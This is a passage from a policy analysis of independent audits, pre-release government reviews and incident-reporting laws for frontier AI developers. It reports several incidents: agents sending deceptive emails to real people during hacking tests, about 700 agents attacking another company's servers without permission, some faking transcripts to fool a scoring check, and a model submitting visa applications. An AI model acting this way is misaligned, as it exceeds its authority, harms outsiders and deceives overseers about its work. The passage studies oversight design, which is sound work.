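Most proposals combine some of these features:

| Design | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the standards | Who can punish a lax auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-hired auditor | The company | The company | The company and auditor, by contract | Usually nobody |
| Pooled fund with random assignment | A lottery | All companies, through a levy | The fund or a regulator | The fund, by giving it no more work |
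| Licensed private verifiers | The company, from a licensed list | The company | The verifiers, with state approval | The state, by withdrawing the licence |
| Insurer-required audit | The insurer, or the company from an approved list | Usually the company | The insurer | The insurer, by rejecting its reports |
| Government examiners | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | The government | The government |
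| Company-hired auditor under an "auditor of auditors" | The company, from an accredited list | The company | The overseer, with government approval | The overseer, through fines or loss of accreditation |

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed licensing private verifiers to certify AI developers. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general designate the verifiers, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against some lawsuits. A later version had a new state commission designate the verifiers instead. This design is appealing because specialists can update their standards faster than a legislature can. But developers would still choose and pay their verifier, so verifiers could compete by being lenient, and legal protection would make a lenient certificate even more valuable. Factories in Gujarat's old system also hired their own certified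 auditors, and that system produced false readings 29% of the time.

Government examiners avoid this competition because the company can't choose who examines it. They could also get legal powers that no private auditor has. But governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and a new administration can change what examiners look for. Curi reports that the White House prefers to let the industry find ways to police itself, so the United States is unlikely to adopt this design soon.

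The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron's. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. *The Launch of AVERI*, by Brundage, argues that a similar body for AI could pay higher salaries than the government while remaining democratically accountable.

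An overseer would provide something like Gujarat's back-checks, but companies would still hire their own auditors. By Duflo and colleagues' reasoning, this leaves much of the original problem unsolved. The overseer should therefore also run the levy and assign the auditors, at least for the riskiest models. Because there are so few auditors, it could begin by assigning only the second team, which checks a sample of the work. The company would still choose its main auditor, but that auditor would know that the second team might repeat any of the tests.

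The overseer would need to be independent too. Brundage expects AVERI to do some of this oversight informally, using "soft pressure". AVERI's funders include Coefficient Giving and several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though no donor provides most of its money. AVERI has many of the same ties as the evaluators it would be judging, so it would be a poor substitute for an official overseer.

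### What insurers would pay for

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a good reason to want the truth. It could offer a lower premium to a company that passes a thorough audit, or refuse to cover one that won't allow an audit. Brundage sees insurance pricing as one way to increase demand for audits without new laws. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require frontier companies that sell to them to have explicit cover for AI risks.

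But an insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay for. Suppose a company's policy pays out at most $500 million, and an audit would lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. (These figures are invented.) The expected benefits are:

- for everyone together, 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million a year
- for the insurer, 0.1% × $500 million = $500,000 a year

The insurer wouldn't pay for a $1 million audit on those terms, even though the audit is worth 100 times its cost. Insurance therefore works better for frequent, moderate losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, than for catastrophes. Frequent losses also give insurers the claims data they need to set prices.

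Insurers and evaluators already have ties. The start-up AIUC, which combines insurance with certification for AI agents, helps fund AVERI. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani is on METR's board. If insurers start to require audits, evaluators should disclose links like these, since the same people could gain from both the requirement and the work it creates.

### Accreditation

Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor is competent and independent enough for a given kind of audit. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on quality. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as *Fortune* disclosed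 alongside the article. The proposals are reasonable, but requiring accreditation for this work would favour firms that already have it.

Existing standards mostly cover how an organisation manages its work. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that certify companies against it. ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence of testing laboratories in general. SOC 2 reports, which are common in the software industry, cover a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. An auditor with these credentials may be very good at checking whether a company followed its release procedure, but the credentials don't show that the auditor can tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

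Newer schemes add technical tests. Desai describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's own certification and includes quarterly retests of AI agents. This should be useful to a business buying an agent, but it's a different job from checking a developer's claims about catastrophic risk.

AEF-1 comes closer to what frontier audits need, but it sets conditions for an evaluation and doesn't test the evaluators' competence. Brundage, whose AVERI colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard".

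Few people have all the skills an audit requires. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence, and that neither background is enough for every part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties. A biosecurity group could then lead on weapons tests while an accounting firm examined the company's records. Anthropic is already working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. A large consultancy has more staff than METR, but it may find it harder to meet the Forum's condition that evaluators do no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

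Strict accreditation requirements now could exclude some of the few people able to do the work, while loose ones could accredit weak auditors. A safer start would be narrow, temporary accreditation for tasks that an examiner can test. For example, an applicant could try to find planted flaws in a model, as the teams in the auditing games did. Even skilled researchers might fail such a test, since the blue team in the sandbagging game wrongly identified all three normal models as sandbagging.

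## What do governments require of audits and incident reports?

Governments have mostly left open who counts as a competent auditor, but several now ask AI companies to use one. Some of these requests have no legal force, while others are laws with fines behind them:

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | What an outsider must check | Who sees reports | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
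| White House accord | No | The six companies that signed | Whether the company's safety controls work | A committee of the company's board | None in law |
| US pre-release reviews | No | Developers of certain closed models | Hacking ability, tested by the government | The government and the developer | None in law |
| UK testing agreements | No | Companies that agree to a test | Whatever the two sides agree | The UK institute and the company, sometimes the public | None in law |
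| EU code of practice | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it binds | Signatories with the most capable models | Each serious risk, with two exceptions | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Mostly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Nothing | The public; a state emergency office for incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
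| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Mostly the same developers | Nothing | The public; a new state office for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Not yet law | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Whether the largest developers' safety plans are adequate | The public; a federal Under Secretary for incidents | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

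### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of checks. A company sets up controls that monitor its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent "external auditor or evaluator" checks them again. A committee of independent board members receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

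Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed it.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some with the president's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

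- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held the board committee's first review.

Nothing fixes when the auditor must finish. Nor does the accord define who is qualified to do the work, as Desai complained.

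The auditor's job is unclear too. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. But the White House said in December that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A good accounting firm could probably check whether staff had reviewed every alarm from a monitoring system, but would struggle to judge whether the model was safe.

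Oddly, companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to check. Each company also seems free to write its own standards.

Some companies may be able to meet the December deadline without hiring anyone new. The accord allows companies to use an "evaluator", METR already has a team inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has presented its agreements with four outside groups as fulfilling its commitments. These are serious evaluators, but none has agreed to check all of a company's controls.

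### The review framework that the public can't read

Under the other American scheme, the government tests models before their release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*.

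The order rules out using any of these measures to create a compulsory licence. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, still describes the order as significant because the classified tests and the review window are the first time the administration has been directly involved in evaluating frontier models before release.

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline and went through it with a few large companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details. The White House declined to comment, so there is no official explanation for the secrecy. The order requires the tests to be classified but neither requires nor forbids publishing the rest.

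Keeping the tests secret is easy to justify, since a developer that had seen the questions could train a model to do badly on them. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the rules on which models count, who the trusted partners are, and what happens to a company's secrets during the review.

Some of those rules have leaked. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either term. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the company's own employees would have limited use of it.

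Testing a nearly finished model avoids some of the substitution problem, because the government tests something close to what customers will get. But testing at that stage is too late to catch problems that arise earlier in development, such as the ones that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This is a large gap, because a check before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards. But a voluntary American scheme was unlikely to attract the Chinese companies that make many of the best open-weight models. Some makers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

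In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as the consumer group Public Citizen. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that they feared a loss of public trust and an advantage for the biggest AI companies. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act.

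These critics want different things once the framework is public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the letter, has pushed for enforceable federal rules. Adam Thierer of R Street told Nolan that the framework was becoming a "de facto licensing regime", more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge. Publishing the framework would help settle some of these disagreements, because outsiders can't tell whether Thierer is right without reading the terms.

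### What happens when a company says no

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested many frontier models before release, but only with the companies' agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The article doesn't give the company's reasons, but it describes a worry in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing the most advanced models.

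The institute's own testing may have been a factor, though this is a guess. In July, models it was testing for hacking ability took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. Anthropic's own hacking tests had also reached real systems, and the company temporarily paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

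On the day of Semafor's report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to the UK institute, which had reviewed OpenAI's incidents, so it wasn't avoiding outsiders altogether. But the UK institute isn't interchangeable with METR. It has government funding and expertise in weapons and hacking, and its testers found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can choose an assessor it prefers and turn away another without explaining why.

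### The EU's external-evaluation duty

The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. Developers can show they comply by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

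A company that signs the code's safety chapter must both test its model and have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. It can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that has been through the full process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any.

The first exception saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates, but the company makes the comparison, and tests can miss new dangers. The second exception, for companies that can't find an evaluator, is understandable when only a handful of groups can do this work. But it weakens the requirement when many new models need checking and evaluators are scarce. The AI Office could limit this by publishing a list of groups with time available, which would make it harder for a company to claim it found nobody.

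The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, doesn't require an outside audit. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, the developer must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company that used none could probably comply by saying so.

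The law also supports auditors indirectly. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who found that a company had left bad results out of a safety claim might therefore give the state evidence of a violation. A company that redacts a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

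New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor negotiated changes, which she signed in March 2026. The final law omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also uses California's revenue threshold and lowers the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A new office in the state's financial regulator will enforce parts of the law and can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

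### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would go further. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists annual third-party audits among developers' duties and puts the bill's main revenue thresholds at $50 million and $5 billion. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no progress beyond referral to two House committees.

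The bill would also have an Under Secretary license private verifiers, and would require the largest developers to have continuing assessments by one of them. King explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the verifier would judge whether a developer's safety framework, if followed, is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. This is better than checking a company only against its own promises. But if developers choose and pay the verifier, the problem that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat remains.

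According to the tracker BillTrack50, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the other instruments in the table gives an American official that power. The bill would also block state laws that impose new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for these risks. Companies would get one set of rules, but if Congress weakened the bill before passing it, California and New York couldn't easily restore the missing requirements through state law.

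The maximum penalties for a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue differ widely. California's is $1 million, or 0.02% of revenue. The FRONTIER Act's would be $90 million, or 1.8%, for one violation lasting 90 days, and the EU's would be $150 million, or 3%.

### When a company has to report an incident

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of essential services; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
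| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | The new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

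Reports under the FRONTIER Act would go to the Under Secretary and to any state attorney general who opts in, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, but the two deadlines start at different points. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which compares the two state laws as they stood in December 2025, reports that New York's period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, while California's starts when the developer discovers it. A company that takes three weeks to determine that what it discovered was an incident could therefore report later under New York's rule than under California's.

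In October, the president's task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately, though no law backs this demand. An Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications prompted the demand, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but discussed no new rules at their first official meeting that week. One of the leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

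### Why the Hugging Face break-in may not count

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
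3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's servers without human permission. The first and third definitions don't cover this because nobody died or was injured. The second doesn't seem to either, since no reported damage came near $1 billion.

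The fourth comes closer to applying. Some of the agents faked their own transcripts during a test of hacking, not deception. But they were trying to fool a scoring check that OpenAI's version of the test did not have, so the company could argue that they did not get around any control. It could also argue that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator might reasonably disagree on both points, but the company decides first whether to report. Goyal and colleagues state that the break-in triggered no mandatory reporting.

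The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches looks like a better fit, because it doesn't require a death. California could add a similar trigger, such as a model getting into someone else's computer system without permission. A company can usually establish within days whether that has happened, and the trigger would also have covered the break-ins during Anthropic's tests. SB 53 requires a yearly review of some definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, but the review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as an incident.

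A poorly defined term can delay a law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

Even with a clear definition, the public will learn little about a particular case, because California keeps incident reports out of public records requests and will publish only anonymous totals each year. Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, and it may lead companies to report more candidly. But when a case is already public, as the Hugging Face break-in was, the state could at least confirm whether it had received a report.

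### Should the terms be voluntary?

Voluntary terms are quicker to agree on than laws. The accord's deadline for hiring an auditor comes about three months after the companies signed it, while the RAISE Act will take effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it. Voluntary terms are also easier to change, which matters because nobody has settled how to test for some of the worst risks. A law that named today's tests might require companies to keep running them after they stopped being useful. The White House has described its approach as collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

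A company can decline to join a voluntary scheme, or leave when the results are likely to be bad, which is when outsiders most need them. California's legislature justified compulsory reporting partly on the ground that some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough on their own. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for industry, argues in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* that voluntary government review may help people understand the risks, but that managing them takes independent checks on whether companies keep their commitments.

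A mandatory test can be nearly as weak as a voluntary one if the agency running it is understaffed. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

It is probably best for the law to make simple duties compulsory and leave the methods open. A law can require a company to have a qualified outside auditor, give that auditor the records, report break-ins by its models within days and tell the truth about its tests, without specifying which tests to run. Regulators or licensed verifiers could then update the technical standards as the science improves. King defends the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds, because it writes duties into law but not detailed technical standards.
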